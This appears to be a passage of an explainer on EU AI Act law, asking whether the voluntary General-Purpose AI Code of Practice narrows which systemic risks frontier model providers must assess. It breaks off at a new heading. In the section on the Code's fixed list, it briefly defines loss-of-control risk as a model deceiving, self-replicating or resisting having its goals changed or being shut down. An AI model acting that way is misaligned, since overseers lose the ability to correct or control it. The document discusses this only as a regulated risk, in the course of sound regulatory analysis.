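# Can the EU's voluntary Code of Practice limit which systemic risks AI providers must assess?

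## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and the Code written under them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires the companies behind the most capable AI models, such as those that power ChatGPT and Claude, to assess and mitigate their models' "systemic risks", a term the Act defines broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how companies can meet their duties under the Act. The Code names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must always assess (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and sets a process for finding others. Does the Act's broad definition or the Code's list decide what a company must assess? And can the European Commission, which enforces the Act's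 rules for these models, require a company to assess a risk that isn't on the list?

The Code exists because the Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out when the Code appeared, companies may therefore not know whether they comply, and regulators may not know whether companies do enough. A list of named risks removes some of that doubt, but it may omit risks that the Act covers. At the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* reported that the most advanced providers must deal with threats to fundamental rights as well as with cyber risks, manipulation and loss of control. Threats to fundamental rights are not among the four risks the Code names. A news agency's paraphrase is weak evidence of what the law means, but this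 is the sort of risk on which the Act and the Code could differ.

### Which companies and which models

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. A system is the product itself, such as a chatbot with its interface. The duties discussed here concern models and fall on the model's provider, meaning the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Building an app on someone else's model does not in itself make a firm the model's provider.

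Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether established in the Union or in a third country. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article's current wording. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains. These rules matter here because most of the companies relevant to this question are American.

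Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties under Article 53, mainly about documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

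A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters while keeping the same text raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

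The threshold is only a presumption. A provider whose model crosses it may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Because hardware and training methods improve, Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold.

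Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to its official question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Act gives them at most two weeks to do so.

### Who supervises them

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, as a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. The Commission acts through the AI Office, a Commission department with no separate legal personality, so any fine or order attributed to the Office is legally the Commission's. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, likewise describes the enforcement powers as the Commission's, exercised through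 the Office.

The AI Board and the scientific panel have advisory roles. The Board has one representative from each member state. It cannot give orders to providers, but the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing whether a code of practice covers the duties in the Act. The scientific panel consists of independent experts. Its most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Both bodies are operating. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported the Board's tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and named Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair.

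The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means, and a provider can challenge a Commission decision there. So neither the Commission nor the experts who wrote the Code can definitively decide what Article 55 means.

### Regulations, guidelines, codes and standards

The several kinds of document related to Article 55 differ sharply in legal force. The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest kind of EU legislation short of the treaties. It applies directly in every member state, with no national law needed to put it into effect. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU "opted for binding rules instead".

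| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | European Parliament and Council (the member states' governments) | Everyone within its scope, directly | The AI Act |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Everyone within its scope; it can supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law | A new figure in place of 10^25 |
| Implementing act | Commission, usually with a committee of member states | Everyone within its scope; it cannot amend the law | Detailed rules for regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI under supervision |
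| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Nobody; whoever meets it enjoys a presumption of conformity | Technical standards for high-risk AI systems |
| Guidelines | Commission | No provider and no court | The guidelines of 18 July 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, with the AI Office organising the work | Nobody by its own force; signatories declare that they intend to follow it | The Code |

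The presumption of conformity in the fourth row means that authorities treat a company that meets the standard as complying with the legal duties the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A standard has this effect only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Like the Code, standards are voluntary, but the law attaches a definite consequence to using them.

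The Commission adopts both delegated and implementing acts, and both are binding. A delegated act can change the law it is made under, while an implementing act only sets uniform conditions for applying that law. Changing the compute threshold alters the text of the AI Act, so it requires a delegated act, which either the Parliament or the Council can block within three months.

The difference once mattered for codes of practice too. As adopted in 2024, Article 56(6) let the Commission use an implementing act to give a code "general validity" within the Union, a status the Act never defined. The EU replaced that paragraph in July 2026. Under the new version, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission still assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result, but it can no longer grant general validity.

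A voluntary code ranks below a regulation, so it cannot rewrite a duty in the AI Act. Changing such a duty ordinarily takes new legislation, which is how the EU changed the Act in 2026. But Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Code names only four risks, so if a company can demonstrate compliance by following it, the Code might still shape the duty in practice.

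### When the rules took effect

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, set out in the current text of Articles 111 and 113 (available in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). The chapter on general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine their providers, applied only from 2 August 2026.

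The Code came out on 10 July 2025, shortly before the first of these dates, and the Commission's guidelines followed on 18 July. Providers had duties for the next year, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission says it spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it still regards such talks as its first choice.

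Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had stronger enforcement powers. It can demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August.

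Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so this extension covers a shrinking share of the models people use.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, left these dates unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act about uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose AI models, it changed only Article 56(6), so the duty to assess systemic risks is the same today as when the Code was written.

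### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose AI models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, currently a handful of companies. This chapter contains the list of four risks.

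A provider signs the Code with a form and an email, signaling its "intent to adhere" to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In return, the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance another way. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works to have the Code applied consistently.

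Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September 2026, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight names had disappeared, including Accexible, Lawise and re-inventa, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so the shorter list is weak evidence of any change in support for the safety chapter. The Commission believes that most of the providers to whom that chapter matters have signed.

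xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears separately, because it signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It announced this on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said that it supports AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. For transparency and copyright it must now show compliance by other adequate means. On systemic risk it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

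Meta refused the whole Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). This is the opposite of the worry about unlisted risks, which is that the Code might let providers do less than the law requires. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

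Meta's absence from the Code matters more now that its models have improved. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that a genuinely open model is exempt from some of the paperwork under Article 53. That exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is such a model and Meta offers it in the EU, Meta must carry out the full Article 55 assessment, whether or not the weights are open, and must satisfy the Commission without relying on the Code.

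## What the Act itself requires providers to assess

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must work out from the Act alone what to assess. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess systemic risks, and Article 3(65) defines those risks. Article 55 does not oblige anyone to assess a risk outside that definition, however serious. Most disagreements about what providers must assess are therefore about the definition.

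### The definition in Article 3(65)

The definition, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows unchanged after the 2026 amendments, sets three conditions:

- Specificity: the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- Market impact: it has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- Propagation: it can spread "at scale across the value chain".

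All three must hold. The alternatives lie inside the market condition, which a risk can meet in two ways. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to any of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society as a whole. Harm to one of the five is enough, and it need not have happened yet if it is reasonably foreseeable. Set out as a formula:

systemic risk = specificity AND (market impact through reach OR market impact through harm to at least one of the five interests) AND propagation

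The Act's reach criterion matters for models that many products depend on. If thousands of firms build on one model and it fails, the disruption could affect the market even if it harms nobody's health or rights.

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore be as large a risk as a frequent but milder harm.

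The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to both the Union market and fundamental rights. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish an economic reading of "market" from a broader one. On the economic reading, only commercial effects count. The Act's roots in product-safety law support this reading, as does its legal basis, a treaty article on harmonising the internal market. On the broader reading, which Hacker and colleagues prefer, the Union market is a legal creation with fundamental rights built into it, so a serious harm to those rights is itself an impact on the market. They concede that the wording does not settle the point, since the definition still requires a market impact as well as a harm. The choice matters mainly for injuries to dignity or privacy, whose economic effects are hard to see, because most other harms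 large enough to worry a regulator also cost somebody money.

The value chain runs from the model's provider, through the firms that build products on the model, to the businesses and people who use those products. Hacker and colleagues contrast this "vertical" spread with the "horizontal" spread among users that concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A risk meets the propagation condition if it could spread along the value chain, even if it has not yet done so. The Act's grammar leaves a small doubt about whether this condition applies to every systemic risk or only to those that qualify through negative effects. Hacker and colleagues apply it to all systemic risks, and the choice makes little difference because risks from a model with wide reach will nearly always have a way to spread.

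### The examples in recital 110

The definition contains no examples, but the Act's preamble does. The preamble's numbered paragraphs, called recitals, give the lawmakers' reasons for the articles. *Recital 110* begins with systemic risks that "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. It then lists harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

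A longer list follows of risks that international approaches have "so far" identified. It covers:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to making weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
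- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city".

Several of these correspond to the four risks on the Code's list, but bias and privacy have no entry of their own there.

Recitals do not bind on their own, though courts and authorities read the articles in their light, according to the reference page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's actual provisions. Recital 110 is therefore good evidence against any reading of Article 3(65) that would exclude most of the recital's examples, but it cannot exempt a risk from any of the article's three conditions. For example, the recital mentions discrimination, but a provider or a court must still ask whether a particular risk of discrimination is specific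 to high-impact capabilities, affects the market and can spread.

### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" excludes

Specificity is the hardest condition to apply and excludes the most risks. High-impact capabilities are by definition those of the most advanced models, so this condition ties systemic risk to those models. Hacker and colleagues find three possible meanings of specificity.

On the category reading, a type of risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced models alone pose it. Almost nothing would qualify. Older models can also give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism, so the definition would exclude these categories, and with them much of what recital 110 lists.

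On the level reading, a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater, though older models may pose the same type of risk. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year with help from an older model and a 5% chance with help from a frontier model, and does the same damage either way. This risk counts because the frontier model makes it five times as large. An equally severe harm that has a 30% chance with either model is a larger risk, but it does not count because the frontier model adds nothing to it.

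On the shared-capability reading, a capability is high-impact if the most advanced models have it, even if older models have it too. Writing text and generating images would then be high-impact capabilities, and many everyday harms would qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition than the Act contains, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which defines "risk" as a matter of degree, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The shared-capability reading fits badly with Article 51, which identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute. Training a model that can write a paragraph doesn't require 10^25 operations. Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, also supports the level reading because it attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

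The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The level reading excludes many social harms, such as false statements by chatbots, known as hallucinations. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues, who reported in 2024 hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but if errors become rarer as models improve, they are hard to call specific to the best models. A provider would have to find that the remaining errors do more damage, perhaps because a capable model makes them more convincing. Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road" to recognition as a systemic risk.

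The definition of systemic risk does not exclude harms to fundamental rights as a class. Fundamental rights are one of the five interests it lists, and SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, a legal news report on the July 2025 guidelines, gives risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk, alongside safety and loss of control. On the level reading, whether a particular risk qualifies depends on evidence of how much worse the most advanced models make it.

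That comparison has a weakness because the Act does not specify which less advanced models to use. A current model may greatly increase the risk of a cyberattack compared with a model from several years ago, but only modestly compared with last year's best model, even though the danger is greater than ever. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which an older model can stop being among the most advanced when better ones appear, while its uses and dangers stay the same.

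### The duty in Article 55(1)

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Two concern finding risks. The other two, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure, matter less here.

Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model behave badly) "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The word "identifying" is important because a provider that tests only for risks it has named in advance can confirm or rule out those risks but is unlikely to find others.

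Point (b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Because a risk need only be "possible", a provider cannot wait for proof that it exists before assessing it; the assessment is how the provider finds out. The risk must still be one that would meet all three conditions in Article 3(65) if it turned out to be real.

The Act does not define "at Union level". The phrase probably excludes harms too small or too local to matter to the Union as a whole. It can hardly require that the harm reach every member state, since recital 110 includes a chain reaction confined to one city.

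The word "sources" means that providers must assess the causes of a harm as well as the harm itself. Recital 110 lists factors that influence systemic risks, including misuse, the model's reliability and fairness, its autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it, and the chance that someone removes its safeguards. A provider assessing cyber risk must therefore consider how well its model finds software vulnerabilities, who can access that capability, and how easily they could get past the model's refusals.

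The risks may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Including development fits awkwardly with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duty as starting once the model is on the market, but covering risks that arose while the provider was building it.

One could argue that this wording allows a provider to assess some systemic risks and leave out the rest. Point (b) does not contain the word "all", and nobody can study every conceivable harm in depth. EU law also has a general principle of proportionality, under which burdens should not exceed what their purpose requires.

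The argument against is stronger. Point (b) does not contain "selected" or "most serious" either, and Article 3(65) already narrows the risks by requiring specificity, a significant market impact and the ability to spread. Another recital of the EU AI Act restates the duty to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, again without limiting it to selected ones. EU lawmakers could have listed the risks, as they did two years earlier in the Digital Services Act, which sets out four categories of systemic risk that the largest platforms must assess. In the AI Act they wrote a general definition instead. Article 56(2) expects codes of practice to identify types of systemic risk, but Article 55(1) does not limit the duty to those types.

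Proportionality lets providers decide which risks to examine first and how deeply, and they can dismiss an implausible one after a short look. But the Act's text does not support leaving out a possible systemic risk without examining it at all.

### Is the definition too vague to fix a class of risks?

This assumes that Article 3(65) has enough content to separate systemic risks from others. Carey (2025) doubts that it does, arguing in *Regulating Uncertainty* that lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and so made that uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular because it measures advanced models against the most advanced models. The compute threshold puts a model in the regulated class but doesn't identify which dangers to look for. Carey borrows the sociologist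 Niklas Luhmann's description of legal formulas so empty that they leave every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening.

Carey expects the companies that build the models to supply the missing content, because they have most of the expertise. He predicts they will favour risks they can measure with technical tests over threats to democracy or fundamental rights, which are more diffuse.

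The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper in which Theodoros Karathanasis argues that the Act's terms "high-impact" capabilities and "significant impact" on the market are unclear and partly redundant. He says they allow two interpretations of where a systemic risk comes from and how far its effects must extend, and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. For instance, a company might accept that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic".

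The complaint about redundancy is weaker than the one about circularity. The phrases are similar, but one concerns what a model can do and the other concerns the consequences, and a risk can easily meet one condition without the other. The circularity is real, but it mainly causes the boundary to shift over time. The boundary still has meaning because, at any given time, there are models that most experts would call the most advanced.

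Hacker and colleagues also criticize the definition severely, but they still reach conclusions by applying it. They find that large-scale discrimination meets it, that hallucinations probably do not, and that environmental damage does, because the most advanced models consume disproportionate amounts of energy and water. Others could dispute the environmental finding, since the environment is not among the five interests and would have to come in through public health or society as a whole, but such disputes are ordinary when a legal term is broad. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, takes a similar view in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). He writes that many of the most consequential provisions have "more than one reasonable interpretation", and that the task is to identify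 where the uncertainty lies.

One of Carey's own examples also supports a broad definition. EU fishing rules once regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this, because catching the large fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. Carey uses the case to show how law can depend on science that later changes. But the fishing rule was precise, and a fixed list of AI risks could become outdated in the same way.

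The definition fairly clearly covers some risks but leaves many others uncertain, mostly because of the specificity condition. Even where the definition is vague, the legal power to decide what it means belongs to the Court of Justice, not to providers. But Carey is right about what happens in practice, because the provider makes the first judgement and the Court has not yet ruled on what a systemic risk is.

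### Three test cases

Three risks show where the definition gives a clear answer and where it does not. The table uses the level reading of specificity.

| Condition | Help with a biological weapon | Mass production of sexual images without consent | Biased output across recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Satisfied | Probably missing | Doubtful |
| Negative effect on one of the five interests | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
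| Significant impact on the Union market | Satisfied | Doubtful on the economic reading | Satisfied |
| Can spread along the value chain | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

**Help with a biological weapon.** A model might guide someone with little training through work that once required an expert. Hacker and colleagues use this kind of risk to illustrate the level reading. On that reading, older models may offer some help, but the risk is systemic if the most advanced ones give an attacker significantly more. A deliberate epidemic would damage public health, security and the economy. The risk also meets the propagation condition, which concerns how the risk spreads through the value chain rather than how the disease spreads between people, because the dangerous capability passes to every product built on the model unless someone blocks it. Recital 110 explicitly mentions biological risks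 and lower barriers to weapons, so a provider would struggle to argue that this risk is outside the definition.

**Mass production of sexual images of real people without their consent.** Grok, xAI's model, has already produced such images at scale on the social network X, as Hacker and colleagues describe. The harm to fundamental rights is beyond serious dispute. A recital of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law, describes systems that make this material as enabling "abuse at scale" and posing a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Whether the harm also has a significant market impact depends on whether "market" includes the rights that the market's legal order protects.

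The specificity requirement is harder to meet. Ordinary image models can already "undress" people in photographs, and Hacker and colleagues cite this as an example of severe harm from models that are not at the frontier. A frontier model may produce more realistic pictures or understand a casual request better, and the risk could still qualify if that made the harm significantly more likely or more severe. In the Grok case, however, much of the scale of the harm came from the platform. The risk would easily meet the requirement on the shared-capability reading, because the most advanced models can generate images.

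The EU's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make such images, if that is the system's purpose or if it is a foreseeable, reproducible result that the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It concerns systems, while Article 55 concerns models, so it does not decide whether the provider of the underlying model must assess the risk. It also does not show that lawmakers thought the risk fell outside Article 55, since they can ban a system and still require the provider of the underlying model to study it.

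**Biased output across recruitment.** If hundreds of hiring tools relied on one model that rated applicants from some ethnic groups slightly lower than equally qualified others, those applicants would be at a disadvantage at every company using the tools, not just at one prejudiced employer. Propagation is thus clearer here than in the weapons case. Market impact is clear even on the economic reading because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best.

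Specificity is again in doubt, and the evidence is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which human or AI feedback during training reduced some explicit biases in larger models. Other work found that implicit bias, which appears more in a model's associations and choices than in its open statements, seemed to increase with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues also cite Jeong and colleagues (2024), who found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that greater scale did not guarantee fairness.

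Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. Their main reason is that firms use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more, so the same bias does more harm. But wide use is reach, which the definition already counts under market impact. If reach could also establish specificity, that condition would exclude very little. The best reply is that firms delegate hiring decisions to these models because the models are so capable, so the wide use results from high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 gives this some support, since it lists bias and discrimination and describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. A court could accept or reject this reply on a reasonable reading of the text.

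Other parts of the Act partly overlap with Article 55. The postponed rules for high-risk systems will cover recruitment tools, but they do not relieve the model's provider of its duties under Article 55. The 2026 amendments also added Article 4a, which allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Article 4a does not require providers to look for bias, but it makes it harder for them to argue that data protection law prevented them from checking.

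## What the Code asks signatories to assess, and what they have done

The Code's Safety and Security chapter divides the general duty in Article 55 into ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. Whether a signatory must look into discrimination, or any other risk outside the four, depends mainly on Commitment 2. In the full text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model". That sentence does not limit the commitment to listed risks. Under the glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code, so "systemic risk" here has the meaning given in Article 3(65).

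To identify these risks, Measure 2.1 requires signatories to carry out an open search for systemic risks and to include the four on a fixed list, which the Code calls "specified systemic risks". A signatory that assesses those four must still search for others.

### The open search

A signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic, so the threshold for inclusion is low. These risks come from five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which match the five interests in Article 3(65), such as public health and fundamental rights.

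Appendix 1.1 also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. The examples include major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, and sexual images made without consent. Some, such as non-human welfare and the concentration of power, go beyond the examples in recital 110.

One small gap is that Appendix 1.1 has no separate type for risks that affect the market only through the model's reach. But its examples include critical sectors and economic security, so a signatory would struggle to argue that the Code excludes such risks.

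When drawing up the list, signatories must take into account general research, what they know about their own and similar models, information about serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore raise an unlisted risk (one that may meet the Act's definition but is not among the four) without amending the Code. If the Office published evidence that frontier models were making recruitment less fair, every signatory would have to consider it, though none would have to agree that the risk was systemic.

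The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. On nature, Appendix 1.2 repeats the Act's three conditions (specificity, market impact and propagation) and calls them essential. It adds six "contributing" characteristics:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise quickly
- it can trigger other risks
- its effects are hard to reverse
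- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

These six characteristics can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but cannot replace an essential condition. Several fit sudden disasters better than slow, diffuse harms. For example, a few attackers could release an engineered virus that spread quickly and set off other crises. Biased recruitment has none of these three features, however many people it affects, so a signatory that gives the six characteristics much weight will tend to rank it low.

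Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do), and 13 "affordances" and other factors, which concern the setting where people use it. Offensive cyber skill is a capability, discriminatory bias is a propensity, and access to tools is an affordance. The third group also includes the number of businesses using the model. The Code describes these lists as non-exhaustive.

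Finally, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic. The Code sets no score or threshold for this decision and does not require anyone outside the company to approve it. Under the guidance in its recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". Under a recital on precaution, they should also consider where adoption and research are heading, particularly when the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. A signatory that dismissed a risk merely because nobody had measured it would be ignoring this guidance.

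### The fixed list

For the four risks in Appendix 1.4, signatories have no such choice. They must treat each one as identified, even if their model seems unlikely to pose it. Evidence that the risk is low belongs in the later analysis. The Code defines the four as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model enables attacks or accidents of these kinds, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use, or by making the weapons more damaging.
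- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and a model's autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the writing of code to exploit them.
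- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These definitions are broad, but they don't cover the other risks in Appendix 1.1. The entry on manipulation mentions fundamental rights and "exploitation based on protected characteristics", but it concerns the strategic distortion of what people do or believe. A hiring tool can discriminate when ranking applicants without manipulating anyone. A model that produces sexual images of a real person also falls outside all four definitions, unless someone uses the images for a larger purpose, such as discrediting a politician before an election.

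The drafters derived the four specified risks from the same types, characteristics and sources that signatories use in the open search. They also considered international approaches and recital 110 of the AI Act. Appendix 1.4 does not describe the list as complete.

### From identification to the Model Report

Once a signatory has identified a risk, nearly all the later measures apply in the same way whether or not the risk is on the fixed list. They refer repeatedly to "each identified systemic risk".

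The signatory first writes scenarios in which the risk might materialise. It then gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a description such as "moderate". The evaluations must include open-ended testing, which can reveal unanticipated behaviour. Independent external evaluators must also test the model for the risk, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference, or the signatory searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. The second exception may apply more often to unlisted risks because fewer people specialise in testing for them.

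Next, the signatory determines whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified systemic risks, Measure 4.1 requires "tiers", which are measurable levels of risk defined by what the model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

This exception makes sense for discrimination. A model can rank applicants unfairly without any new ability, so the relevant measure is how often and how strongly it favours one group. The exception also suggests that the drafters thought signatories might identify risks outside the four, since they would otherwise have had no reason to write separate rules for them.

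If a risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the signatory must act before proceeding. It can add safeguards, such as filters or training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and then repeat the assessment. If necessary, it must restrict the model or keep it off the market. Signatories must also judge the overall systemic risk, not just each risk separately.

The signatory records the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and include the relevant evaluation results. It must also describe how the signatory searched for risks of the types in Appendix 1.1, so a report that discussed only the four specified risks would be incomplete even if the search found no others.

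| Step | One of the four | Unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Only if the signatory decides that the risk is systemic |
| Scenarios, evaluations and estimates | Required | Required once identified |
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the signatory uses tiers |
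| Action if the risk is unacceptable | Required | Required once identified |
| Model Report | Results and justification | The same once identified, and in any case a description of the search |

### How biased recruitment could drop out

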